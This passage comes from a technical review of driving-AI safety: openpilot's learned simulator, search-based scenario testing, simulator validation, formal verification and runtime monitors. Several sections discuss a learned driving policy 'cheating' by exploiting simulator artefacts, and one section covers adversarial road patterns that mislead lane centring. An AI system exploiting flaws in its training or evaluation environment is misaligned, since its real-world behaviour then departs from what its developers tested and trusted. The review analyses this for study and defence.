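Goff and colleagues also collected field data from 500 users, including how much of the time they drove with the system engaged. The learned policy controlled only the steering on these drives, while a classical cruise control managed the speed, so the data contain no evidence about learned braking. But they show that a policy trained in a simulator could steer ordinary customers' cars, which few of the research policies in the previous two sections did.

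Time engaged measures whether drivers want to use a system, but it is a weak measure of safety because drivers choose when to switch the system on, and usually do so where they expect it to work well. A system that led drivers to use it on harder roads could raise both the time engaged and the risk. Serious failures also barely change the figure because they are short. If the policy makes a dangerous error once in 100 hours and the driver then steers by hand for a minute, the share of time engaged falls by less than 0.02 percentage points.

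The US regulator, NHTSA, is investigating failures of this kind. On 21 September 2026 it opened an inquiry into five crashes in which cars running openpilot hit stopped or slow vehicles in their lane, according to Lambert's *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (2026). The inquiry covers about 30,000 devices, so five crashes would hardly change the average time engaged. Some of the crashes, including at least one that killed people, may have involved software that others had modified, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026). NHTSA suspects that the system failed to detect or respond to the vehicles ahead, which is a different fault from the steering shortcut.

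### A simulator that is itself a neural network

comma.ai had further reasons to replace the redrawn images. The old simulator could reproduce only small changes in speed, so it offered few examples of a car speeding up or slowing down to a sensible pace. In the Experimental mode, where the learned policy controls speed as well as steering, openpilot could keep to whatever speed it started at, such as 55 mph on an empty highway. Any improvement to the policy also risked bringing back the cheating, which, *openpilot 0.11* acknowledges, limited what the developers could change.

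The developers switched to the new simulator in stages. In *openpilot 0.10*, a learned model supplied the paths that the policy should copy, but the images still came from redrawing. The developers also compressed those images as the new simulator would, to check that the lost detail did no harm. *openpilot 0.10.3* changed the simulated disturbances so that each run began with none. The old simulator could start with the car out of place, but the new one continues from recorded frames, so the car starts where its driver put it.

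In the simulator used to train *openpilot 0.11*, one network compresses each pair of camera views from 196,608 numbers to 16,384. A second network, with 2 billion parameters, receives two seconds of past driving and the car's requested movement, and generates up to seven seconds of new video at five frames per second. comma.ai trained this second network on 2.5 million minutes of video, nearly five years of continuous driving. It produces 12.2 frames per second on one graphics processor, so a simulated drive takes less than half as long as a real one.

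If the simulator generated suggested actions for the policy from past data alone, it would not steer back after an error. comma.ai therefore also gives it one second of the recording from later in the same drive, so it can generate a path back to where the car has to end up. The policy receives only the past two seconds and has to learn the same corrections without the later recording. During training, the software also disturbs the steering, pedals and timing, because a real car never follows commands exactly.

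*openpilot 0.11* reports that the new policy settles on a suitable highway speed more reliably and reacts better to parked cars. Users of the nightly test version came to prefer Experimental mode to the older cruise control. These users are not typical drivers, and their preference has the same weakness as a measure that time engaged has.

### Does a smaller policy cheat?

*openpilot 0.11* claims that a policy smaller than its simulator "won't cheat". The reasoning draws on the "Big World Hypothesis", the idea that the world is always too complex for an agent to represent fully. A large network can generate images whose flaws are more varied and less obvious than those produced by a simple redrawing rule, and a small policy could not learn all of these flaws. comma.ai adds that more data and computation make the generated images more realistic, and its measurements of image quality support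 this.

Better images probably make cheating harder. The merging experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which only the larger networks exploited the reward, fit the idea that limited capacity can keep a policy from exploiting some loopholes. But neither result shows that a policy must be large enough to represent the whole simulator before it can cheat. It needs only one cue that goes with the right answer, and in the redrawn images that cue took fewer than ten bits.

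The new simulator could contain such a cue because it generates images using later frames from the recorded drive. Goff and colleagues show generated traffic lights turning green to match those frames. If the images also contained subtler signs of where the recorded car ended up, a policy could learn to follow them, and they would be missing on the road. comma.ai has not reported that this happens. A larger simulator might make it more likely, since it could use the later frames in more ways.

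Another possible leak is the camera movement that the developers request. In September 2026 comma.ai described a fault involving pitch, the dipping and rising of a car's nose as it brakes and accelerates. Its simulated cars had changed speed without the matching pitch, and the company says that a policy can exploit this. With realistic pitch, the policy reached a good highway speed in two of six test runs, compared with none of nine before. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance, but the mechanism does not depend on the size of the simulator. Both kinds of simulator take the requested movement as an input, so even a perfect image generator would draw an impossible movement if it were requested.

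Learned simulators also make errors that don't involve a policy exploiting them. The simulator that Goff and colleagues tested moved the car less than requested. If, for example, a command for a one-metre shift moves the car only 80 centimetres, the policy practises on a car that responds too weakly and may learn corrections that are wrong for a real one. *openpilot 0.11* reports that changing how the simulator generates frames made it follow commands much better. Another limitation, according to Waymo (2026), is that a simulator trained only on a company's own road recordings learns from limited experience. Rare hazards may then look wrong or not appear at all.

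One counterexample would refute the claim as comma.ai states it. Researchers could train a policy in a simulator larger than the policy itself, and test its recovery from the same displaced positions on images from a different source. If it recovered only in its own simulator, they could alter the suspected artefacts while leaving the road unchanged. If the steering changed, that would show the policy was using the artefacts. To support the claim, they would need to vary the sizes of both networks and find that cheating appeared only when the policy was larger than the simulator.

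*openpilot 0.11* reports no such experiment and does not state whether the new policy still has the 700-bit limit, so that limit may be part of the reason no cheating is visible. It would help to test the same manoeuvres in the simulator and in a real car on a track. The self-driving company Waabi does something similar and gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7%, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Waabi devised that measure itself, and a high average could still hide the few situations in which a policy depends on an artefact of the simulator.

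## Searching simulations for failures before release

A policy trained in a simulator can learn shortcuts that fail on the road, but developers also use simulators to look for failures before release, because road testing is too slow. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) states that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that a system's fatality rate matches that of human drivers. A change to the software can require new evidence. Search-based testing uses an optimiser to choose the simulated scenarios, so that most of the computing time goes to scenarios in which the system comes close to failing.

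### A search with three variables

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian who is about to cross a straight road. Three numbers describe the scenario: the car's speed, its distance from the crossing point when the pedestrian sets off, and the pedestrian's walking speed. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, used this scenario to test the emergency braking of Autoware Mini, a research driving system. Their search has six steps:

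1. Draw 20 combinations of the three numbers, spread evenly over the allowed ranges.
2. Simulate each one.
3. Score each run by how close it came to a collision.
4. Pick pairs of high-ranking scenarios and mix their numbers to make new ones.
5. Change some of the new numbers slightly at random.
6. Simulate and score the new scenarios, keep the best of the old and new ones, and go back to step 4 until the time runs out.

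The main score is the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian during the run, and the search tries to minimise it. A second score favours high speed. A separate pass-or-fail rule, which testers call an oracle, fails a run if the car comes within 1 metre of the pedestrian while the car is still moving.

A simplified braking system shows how the steps work together. It reacts when a pedestrian is 2 metres from the middle of the car's path, waits half a second, and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The pedestrian starts 4 metres from the middle and walks towards it at 1 metre per second, so the system reacts after two seconds.

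| Scenario | Car speed | Distance at the start | Distance left after 2 s | Needed to stop | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | 10 m/s | 40 m | 20 m | 11.25 m | 8.75 m |
| Second parent | 12 m/s | 50 m | 26 m | 15 m | 11 m |
| Mixture of the two | 12 m/s | 40 m | 16 m | 15 m | 1 m |
| Mixture, slightly changed | 12.2 m/s | 40 m | 15.6 m | 15.4 m | 0.2 m |

The first three scenarios pass and the last one fails. A search that recorded only passes and failures would have had no basis for keeping the mixture and trying small changes to it. The graded score provides that basis, because a gap of 1 metre is much closer to failure than a gap of 8.75 metres.

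Random sampling ignores the scores of earlier tests. In Sorokin and colleagues' detailed simulator, a test took about 30 seconds, which allowed about 360 tests in three hours. If one combination in 1,000 leads to a failure, 360 random tests have only a 30% chance of including one. A graded score helps the search if it changes gradually from one scenario to similar ones. If the system fails only at one particular angle of the sun, scenarios with a slightly different angle may have ordinary scores, and the search is then little better than random.

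A search for failures in simulation is an optimiser, so it can also find loopholes in its objective. If the objective is to minimise the distance between the car and a pedestrian, the search can reach zero by making the pedestrian walk into the side of a stationary car, although the braking system has done nothing wrong. Requiring the car to be moving excludes this case.

### Four features that share the brakes

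A search can also look for failures that no single function causes. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) tested SafeDrive, a driving system from the Luxembourg company IEE. It has four features: cruise control that also steers, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection, and emergency braking for other obstacles. All four can brake and accelerate, and the first two can steer. At every time step, an integration component receives the features' commands and selects which ones reach the brakes, throttle and steering.

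The features often issue conflicting commands. When a traffic light turns from orange to red, cruise control may accelerate to follow the car ahead while sign recognition brakes. Engineers could give sign recognition priority whenever the car can stop safely, but that depends on its speed, the weather and the car behind. IEE's engineers had written two alternative sets of rules for the conflicts they knew about, so the researchers had two systems to test. Both were executable models of the software, which engineers build before writing the final code.

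In every test, the car followed another car on a road with one pedestrian and one traffic sign. The search varied the starting positions and speeds, the pedestrian's direction, the position of the sign and the density of the fog. The car had to avoid hitting pedestrians, avoid hitting other cars, keep a safe distance, obey stop signs and obey speed limits. Each of these five safety requirements was the responsibility of one feature.

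The search used a separate score for every pairing of a branch in the integration component's rules with a safety requirement:

| Score | What happened in the test |
|---|---|
| Above 2, up to 3 | The integration component did not use this branch |
| Above 1, up to 2 | It used the branch but did not unsafely override the responsible feature |
| Above 0, up to 1 | It unsafely overrode the feature, but the car still met the requirement |
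| 0 | It unsafely overrode the feature and the car violated the requirement |

An override is unsafe if the car brakes less, or accelerates more, than the feature requested. Within each band, the score depends on how far the test was from the next band. A distance x is converted to x/(x + 1), which keeps it below 1. If the component overrides pedestrian protection and the car passes 1.5 metres from the pedestrian, the score is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. If the car passes half a metre away, the score is 0.33.

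Simulations took up to a few minutes each, so the search kept only the test that came closest to zero on each remaining score. Once a test brought a score to zero, the search stored that test and stopped trying to lower that score. An earlier algorithm with a fixed population of 50 had needed more than 24 hours for ten rounds.

The researchers counted a failure as an interaction failure only if the car violated a requirement with all four features running but met it when the responsible feature drove the same scenario alone. They compared the full score with two simpler ones, running each search 20 times for 12 hours on both systems. The figures are the average numbers of interaction failures found.

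| What the score measured | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Branches used | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Branches used and closeness to a violation | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Both of these and unsafe overriding | 5.9 | 7.2 |

Every search ran all the branches of the integration component, so a developer who stopped testing once every branch had run would have missed most of the failures.

The researchers then showed IEE's engineers videos of four randomly chosen failures. The engineers agreed that interactions had caused all four, said they had not known about them, and found ways to change the rules. The paper describes the failures in general as real and previously unknown faults, but four cases are limited support for that. If only two thirds of the failures were genuine, four random picks would still all be genuine about 20% of the time. The comparison with a single feature is stronger evidence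 because it covered every failure, though it was done entirely in simulation.

Later work automated the repair. *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that locates faults spread over several lines of code and fixes several failures at once, in order of severity. The method resolved the interaction failures in two industrial systems with four features in under 16 hours. *FixDrive* (2025) extends automatic repair to Apollo, a complete driving system, with 22 small programs that change its driving strategy in situations such as overtaking and yielding to pedestrians.

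A program can repair priority rules by editing their code. The equivalent for a learned policy is to change the network's weights, and *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists methods that locate faulty weights and search for better values. Like a reward tuned by trial and error, either kind of repair may fit only the scenarios that the developers tried. They can check for this by running a new search for failures on the repaired system.

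### Whether simulated failures are real

A failure found in simulation may be caused by the simulator itself. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish between false alarms, which are failures that would not happen in reality, and false confidence, which arises when a system does better in the simulator than it would on the road. They reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 107 compared the output of sensors or perception software, but only eight reported how often systems passed, failed or disengaged. There is therefore little direct evidence about how many simulated failures recur in real cars.

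An easier check is to try to reproduce the failure in another simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) gives an example in which a lane-keeping network drove along the same 70-metre road in three simulators. It left the lane in Donkey and BeamNG but stayed in it in Udacity.

The MultiSim method runs every test in two simulators at once. Each test is a road of five segments, and the search varies the angle and length of each segment. The score in each simulator is the car's greatest distance from the lane centre, and a run fails if this exceeds 2.2 metres. The search favours roads on which the car does badly in both simulators and by a similar amount.

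To check the results, the researchers repeated a sample of the failures five times each in every simulator that the search had not used. They called a failure valid only if it recurred every time. Across three lane-keeping networks, 47% of the failures from searches in a single simulator were valid, compared with 70% for MultiSim and 65% for an older method that searches separately in two simulators and then exchanges the results.

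This comparison favours MultiSim. A failure from a single simulator had to recur in both of the others, whereas MultiSim's failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur only in the third. If every failure had an independent 70% chance of recurring in each new simulator, the single-simulator figure would be 0.7² = 49%, close to the measured 47%. Much of the gap may therefore exist because MultiSim had already filtered out failures that occurred in only one simulator.

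Earlier filtering still saves engineers from studying false alarms, but it does not always yield more valid failures. For DAVE-2, one of the three networks, searching in the Udacity simulator alone produced about as many valid failures as the best pair of simulators. For TCP, another of the networks, two of the three pairs produced clearly more than any single simulator.

The choice of simulators also matters. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for DAVE-2 but only about 25% for TCP. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that this pair, whose physics differ, is better at exposing steering faults, while BeamNG and Udacity, which render scenes differently, are better at exposing perception errors.

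Even a valid failure has been reproduced only in simulators. The researchers gave all three simulators the same asphalt road, green grass and sunny weather, so a network that struggled with this artificial scenery could fail in all of them and still drive well on a real road. A failure in only one simulator could also be genuine if that simulator models something important that the others leave out.

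### Choosing a simulator for each test

Running every scenario in two detailed simulators is slow. Sorokin and colleagues designed SimFusion to save time by predicting when a fast, simplified simulator will give the same result as a detailed one. They ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator and trained classifiers to predict agreement from each scenario's numerical parameters. During a search, SimFusion uses the fast simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and the detailed one otherwise.

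The two kinds of simulator agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner. These figures overstate how well the fast simulators perform, because most scenarios were harmless and passed in both, and only 1.7% failed in both.

The researchers ran six searches of each type in three scenarios, then repeated the reported failures in the detailed simulator. The table gives the average number of failures confirmed per search. The searches with predicted scores used a model to estimate a scenario's score, and skipped the simulation when the estimate was clear enough.

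| Scenario | Fast simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Predicted scores | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing (Autoware Mini) | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Slower car cutting in (Autoware Mini) | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Highway lane change (FrenetiX) | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone and needed 31% fewer detailed simulations. Relying on the fast simulator can be risky. In the cutting-in scenario, it produced no confirmed failures in about 600 tests per search.

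Much of the gain seems to come from mixing the simulators, and a smaller part from the predictions. SimFusion's advantage shrank to 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX when the researchers compared it with picking a simulator at random for each test. This implies that random choice found about 36 failures for FrenetiX, far more than the 16 from detailed simulation alone.

The counts are also of failing scenarios, not separate defects. When the researchers grouped similar failures in the pedestrian scenario, SimFusion's failures covered 94% of the groups, compared with 60% for the detailed simulator alone. But SimFusion's failures were spread less evenly across the groups, so many of the 247 were probably near-repeats.

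SimFusion also misses failures. The researchers took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and ran them in the detailed one, where 20% of the pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the lane-change scenarios failed. Developers therefore still have to run a particular scenario in the detailed simulator to know that it is safe.

### Starting from near misses

A simulated drive that ends without a collision may still have come close to one. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that starts from these near misses. It uses the recorded positions, speeds and turning rates to work out which vehicles and pedestrians could have crossed the car's path, and ranks the moments by risk. It then cuts out a clip lasting three or five seconds on either side of each risky moment and runs four variants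 of each clip, swapping the nearest vehicle for a different model or changing its steering.

Naziri and colleagues tested Foresee on two learned driving systems in the CARLA simulator, starting from more than 200 collision-free drives. With ten-second clips and up to four moments per drive, Foresee found an average of 122 collisions. Choosing the moments at random found 53, and choosing them with SelfOracle, a monitor that looks for unfamiliar camera images, found 88. Foresee found collisions 2.49 times as fast as random choice and 1.42 times as fast as SelfOracle.

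Most of the improvement came from one driving system, InterFuser, for which Foresee found 94 collisions and random choice found 33. For Transfuser, Foresee found 28 and random choice found 21, a very small difference compared with the variation between runs.

Naziri and colleagues also made variants of nearly every second of the InterFuser drives, which took 43 days of computing and produced 233 collisions. Foresee found 40% as many. It also found failures in drives where DriveFuzz, an established test generator, had found none, which raised the total number of failures found by up to 94%.

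The researchers aimed to keep the variants close to the original drives, because nearly any drive will end in a collision if another road user behaves wildly enough. But the tool draws the new steering value at random from the simulator's full range. Some collisions may therefore have followed a swerve that no driver could have avoided, and these would be weak evidence of a fault in the system under test.

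### What a search leaves open

A search can show that a system fails in a simulated scenario, but it does not measure how often the system would fail on the road. In the pedestrian scenario, 20% of the tests failed when the search used only the detailed simulator, and 60% failed with SimFusion. Both searches tested the same driving system, so the difference reflects how well each search focused on dangerous scenarios.

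Estimating a failure rate requires knowing how common each scenario is in traffic. Importance sampling uses this information to correct for the deliberate choice of dangerous tests:

failure rate ≈ (1/N) × Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the failed tests

where N is the number of tests, p(x) is the probability of scenario x in traffic and q(x) is the probability that the tester draws it. Suppose one type of scenario makes up 1 in 10,000 encounters on the road but half of 200 tests, and 60 of those 100 tests fail. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and the estimated rate is 60 × 0.0002/200, or 6 failures in 100,000 encounters. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, list a 2020 study that applied this method to an early version of openpilot. It does not work directly with the evolving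 searches described above, because q changes with every round and nobody knows its value. Reliable values of p are also hard to get for rare events.

A search also finds only the failures that its pass-or-fail rule covers. In the SafeDrive study, a car that slowed to 4 km/h at a stop sign and rolled through it did not count as a failure. MultiSim would pass a car that weaved 2 metres either side of the lane centre. Foresee counted only collisions, and none of the emergency-braking rules would detect a car that brakes hard on an empty road because it has mistaken a sign for a vehicle. Designers often do not anticipate unintended behaviour, so they may not have written a rule against it.

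The choice of variables also limits which failures a search can find. SafeDrive's tests varied the fog but always had one car ahead and one pedestrian, so they could not reveal a failure that requires two pedestrians. Adding variables gives the search more combinations to cover. Engineers can still learn more from each failure by extracting rules that describe which combinations of values are dangerous.

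If a search finds no failures, the system may be safe, or the score may have given the search too little guidance. A search may also stop finding new failures before it has found most of them. The number of failures found in SafeDrive stopped rising after about ten hours with all three scores, including the one that found fewer than one failure on average in the first system.

### Proofs about learned controllers

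Formal verification can cover conditions that lie between the tests. Fog density varies continuously, so tests cannot include every density, but a mathematical argument can prove bounds on a network's behaviour across the whole range.

Consider a tiny network that receives the strength of the fog, s, from 0 (clear) to 1 (dense), and produces the steering error

error = 1 − ReLU(2s − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2s)

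where ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. Tests at s = 0 and s = 1 both give an error of 0, but at s = 0.5 the error is 1. Each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1 over the full range, so a simple calculation shows that the error must lie between −1 and 1. This bound is correct but too wide, since the error is never negative. Splitting the range at 0.5 tightens it. In each half, one of the terms is always zero, and the bound becomes 0 to 1, which is exact.

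Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied a more refined version of this method to four small networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. For each of two roads, they trained one network in clear conditions only and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. At points along each road, they blended a clear image with one of the same view in bad conditions, so that the strength of the disturbance was again a single number. They split the range of that number into 16 parts.

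They then needed to know how large a steering error the car could tolerate. By their formula, a constant error δ, in radians, moves the car sideways by

y = v²T²δ / (2L)

after T seconds, where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles. The car had 0.67 metres to spare on each side and was travelling at 8.94 metres per second (32 km/h). With L = 3.005 metres and T = 1.85 seconds, the limit is about 0.84 degrees. The researchers certified a network if the disturbance could not push its average steering change along the road beyond this limit.

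The researchers compared the certificates with simulated drives in fog, at night and in low sun. On the highway, all six verdicts matched the drives. This is weaker support than it appears, because the researchers had chosen T from the steering errors at which cars left the lane on that same highway, although the verdicts also held for a range of other values of T. They kept T unchanged for the second, urban road. There, the method did not certify the three cases in which the car left its lane. It also did not certify two of the three in which the car stayed in its lane, because fog or darkness that varied along the road could have pushed the average error over the limit.

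Ghalan and colleagues also present two cases as possible failures at strengths between those tested. The network trained only in clear conditions stayed within the limit on the urban road at full fog and at full low sun, but exceeded it at intermediate strengths. The car left its lane in both conditions, but those drives were at full strength, so the errors at intermediate strengths cannot explain why it did. More likely, averaging over the whole road hid large errors in particular places, or the car drifted to positions missing from the analysed images. The researchers call this evidence preliminary and plan to run drives at intermediate strengths.

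Each bound took a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as simulating one case, and covered more combinations than anyone could drive. But the networks were small, with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU units, and controlled only the steering. The researchers did not verify the larger networks they had used to train these. They also dropped rain, because the simulator draws it at random and a blend of two images cannot represent it.

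In their 2021 survey, Zhong and colleagues found that nobody had proposed a way to verify a complete driving system, mainly because perception networks are hard to analyse. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) describes controllers that receive a few numbers, such as position and speed, as relatively straightforward to verify, but still treats systems that work from images as a separate category. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) note that exact methods are difficult to scale to deeper networks and to systems with many variables.

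Proofs about a moving car are harder still, because each command changes the next input. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that some methods analyse the network and the vehicle's motion separately, which works better for large networks but makes the results harder to combine. According to *Vancomycert* (2026), tools that track the possible positions step by step can cover only a limited time because their approximation errors build up. Researchers have obtained guarantees without a time limit for neural networks in aircraft collision avoidance. They first proved that a set of allowed actions is safe, then showed that the network always stays within it.

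Simulation and search remain the practical option for a complete driver-assistance system, while proofs can cover small components whose inputs and safety limits engineers can define exactly. Both approaches depend on someone stating the right requirement. For example, a proof that a car will stay in its lane does not rule out needless braking.

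## Detecting failures while the car is driving

Searches and proofs miss some failures before a car reaches customers. A monitor, which is separate software that watches the controller on the road, can help avoid these failures. It calculates a risk score many times a second. When the score passes a threshold, the monitor warns the driver, brakes, or hands control to a simpler backup controller.

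The score may measure how much the current image differs from the training data, how uncertain the policy is, or how close the planned motion comes to breaking a physical safety rule. Other designs include the monitor described in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which is for policies that put their plans into words and checks whether the path matches the description.

A monitor's detection rate is the share of failures it flags in advance, and its false-alarm rate is the share of safe moments when it raises an alarm. Whether an alarm is useful depends on how long before the failure it comes.

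### Unfamiliar camera images

Many monitors of this type use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then redraws it. Developers train it on images like those the policy learned from, so it redraws familiar scenes well. If the training data contained no snow-covered roads and the car meets one, the redrawn image differs more from the original. The monitor raises an alarm when the difference is too large.

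SelfOracle, which works this way, detected 77% of failures in a 2020 study. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025) tested five versions of it on 196 simulated crashes, and the versions detected between 0% and 55% of them. The version that detected 55% also raised false alarms in 6.4% of safe cases.

Zhang and colleagues propose a different test, in which an image generator adds something like snow to the scene and the monitor checks whether the steering changes. This detected 72% of crashes but raised false alarms in 15% of safe cases. They report that 66% of the method's alarms were correct, compared with 37% for the best autoencoder. However, they tested their method on 480 safe cases and the autoencoder on 2,848. With 2,848 safe cases for both, about 25% of their method's alarms would have been correct. The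 image generator is also too slow to use in a moving car.

A more basic difficulty is that unfamiliar scenes are often harmless and familiar ones can be dangerous. For example, the imitation policies that stayed stopped at green lights did so at ordinary junctions. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) measured how well unfamiliarity predicts the errors of VAD, a research driving policy, on recorded drives. It counted a planned path as a failure if it was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's, or if it would have caused a collision that the human avoided. When one failure and one success were picked at random, the failure had the more unfamiliar camera image 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. For a network that maps lanes, the figure was up to 73%.

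A small network that received only the car's motion, the navigation command and VAD's planned path picked out the failure 90% of the time. That figure overstates the network's ability, because the planned path is part of the definition of failure. When Advani and colleagues used it to predict whether the path would pass within a metre of another road user, it succeeded 70% of the time.

### The policy's own uncertainty

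One way to measure uncertainty is to run the network several times on the same input, switching off a different random selection of its units each time, and see how much the outputs vary. Suppose four runs place the left lane line 1.7, 1.8, 1.8 and 1.9 metres from the car. The standard deviation is 7 centimetres. If they place it at 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4 metres, the average is still 1.8, but the standard deviation is 45 centimetres. A spread that large suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

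This technique, called dropout, takes computing time. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) used four extra runs of the planning part of a network, while a small network trained to predict risk needed one run.

A driving policy's uncertainty is only loosely related to whether it fails. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), simulated cars failed in 1.0% of the least uncertain tenth of episodes and 15.0% of the most uncertain tenth. An alarm that went off in the most uncertain tenth would therefore be false about 85% of the time. The best uncertainty measure in *Centaur* (2025) flagged 62.8% of a planner's failures. A policy can also be wrong when its uncertainty is low, particularly if it relies on a shortcut that always worked in training.

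A car can use an uncertainty estimate to change how it drives. In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) modified the then-current version of openpilot to resist patterns on the road that can mislead a lane-centring system and pull the car sideways. Openpilot's confidence in the lane lines dropped as the car approached such a pattern. When it fell below a threshold, the modified version reused the most confident of the last seven camera frames and estimated the uncertainty of each lane line with 20 dropout runs. It then assumed a narrower lane, relied more on the less uncertain line, and braked.

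In a closed-loop simulation at 20 metres per second, the car moved 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways with the original openpilot, enough to leave the lane. With the modified version it moved 0.1 to 0.4 metres, a reduction of 55% to 91% depending on the pattern. But the patterns targeted the original software, and an attacker who knew about the monitor might design one that keeps the confidence high. Jiao and colleagues also do not report how often confidence would drop on ordinary roads, where each drop would make the car brake.

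A monitor can learn which internal states of a policy tend to come before a failure, instead of measuring uncertainty. In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained small monitors to do this for three research policies. They fixed the alarm thresholds before testing the monitors on 220 new simulated routes. Failures included collisions, running red lights and leaving the route.

| Driving policy | Failures detected | False alarms | Average warning |
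|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 72% | 6.4% | 1.16 s |
| UniAD | 72% | 5.5% | 1.18 s |
| VAD | 69% | 2.7% | 1.07 s |

The average warning time counts a missed failure as zero seconds, so the average for detected failures was higher, at about 1.6 seconds. If a driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car slows by only about 17 km/h before the failure. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the alarm is also on for three minutes in every hour of safe driving.

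For DriveTransformer, a simpler monitor did better than the one by Liang and colleagues on an earlier set of routes. It checked only whether the policy's plans and commands changed abruptly, and detected 60% of failures with 4.3% false alarms, compared with 44% and 5.2% for theirs. Advani and colleagues similarly found no clear benefit from adding VAD's internal states to a monitor that already used the car's motion and planned path.

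### Checking the planned motion

A rule-based monitor ignores how the policy chose its plan and calculates whether the car could still stop. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published in 2017, sets a minimum gap to the car ahead:

gap = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

where v is the car's speed, t its response time, a the acceleration it might still have during that time, and b its braking afterwards. The car ahead travels at speed u and might brake at c.

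*AutoAgent0* (2026) tested RSS with a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² during that time, and braking of 4 m/s² for the following car and 8 m/s² for the car ahead. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the following car covers 21 metres during the response time and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs 22²/(2 × 4) = 60.5 metres to stop, while the car ahead needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. Behind a stationary obstacle, it is 21 + 60.5 = 81.5 metres.

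A gap of 56.5 metres takes 2.8 seconds to drive, longer than the two seconds that road-safety advice commonly recommends. In busy traffic, a monitor with these settings would often signal the car to brake. If the designer assumes that the car itself can also brake at 8 metres per second squared, the minimum gap shrinks to about 26 metres, which would be too short on a wet road.

*Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that forecasts where the car and other road users will be over the next three seconds. The monitor enlarges vehicle outlines as the forecast gets less certain, and checks for overlaps between the car and other road users. If most of its recent checks predict a hazard, a rule-based controller takes over until the driving policy's plans have been safe for a while.

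In tests of three policies on 240 simulated routes, the monitor took over within the three seconds before 94% of violations, such as collisions or missed stop signs. By the same three-second criterion, 36% of its takeovers were unnecessary. The whole system, including the backup controller, prevented about 64% of the violations. When Wang and colleagues gave the monitor the true positions of all road users, 31% of takeovers were still unnecessary, so poor perception explains only a small part of the unnecessary takeovers. The rest may come from wrong forecasts, or from justified takeovers that came more than three seconds before a violation would have happened.

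The monitor also took 0.37 seconds per check, mostly to build an overhead view from the camera images. A car at 30 metres per second covers 11 metres in that time.

### Missed hazards and false alarms

Lowering an alarm threshold catches more hazards but also causes more false alarms. Wang and colleagues varied how many recent checks had to predict a hazard before the backup controller took over from UniAD.

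| Checks needed | Violations preceded by a takeover | Takeovers that were necessary | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 30% | 78.5 |
| 3 of 5 | 100% | 50% | 80.6 |
| 4 of 5 | 100% | 67% | 83.6 |
| 5 of 5 | 67% | 57% | 68.7 |
| 8 of 10 | 50% | 60% | 64.6 |

Requiring four out of five checks removed many needless takeovers, and the monitor still caught every violation. Stricter requirements made it miss some. The test used only ten routes, so the percentages depend on a few events.

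*AutoAgent0* shows that an overly cautious monitor can keep a car from finishing its route in time. The monitor scores each planned path and rejects those below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.43, the car had 0.059 collisions per route and ran out of time on 2 of 34 routes. At 0.84, it had no collisions but ran out of time on 12 routes, usually because it was standing still.

Other monitors in that study had a similar effect. The unmonitored policy completed 63.8% of routes successfully. Adding RSS lowered this to 55.6%, and adding an uncertainty monitor lowered it to 46.3%. The results partly reflect how the researchers connected the monitors. The car carried out a braking request only if a separate formula ranked it above the policy's plan. In one scene, RSS requested braking for crossing animals, but the formula ranked the policy's plan higher. The uncertainty alarm had to last for three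 updates, and in another scene it did not last long enough for the car to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

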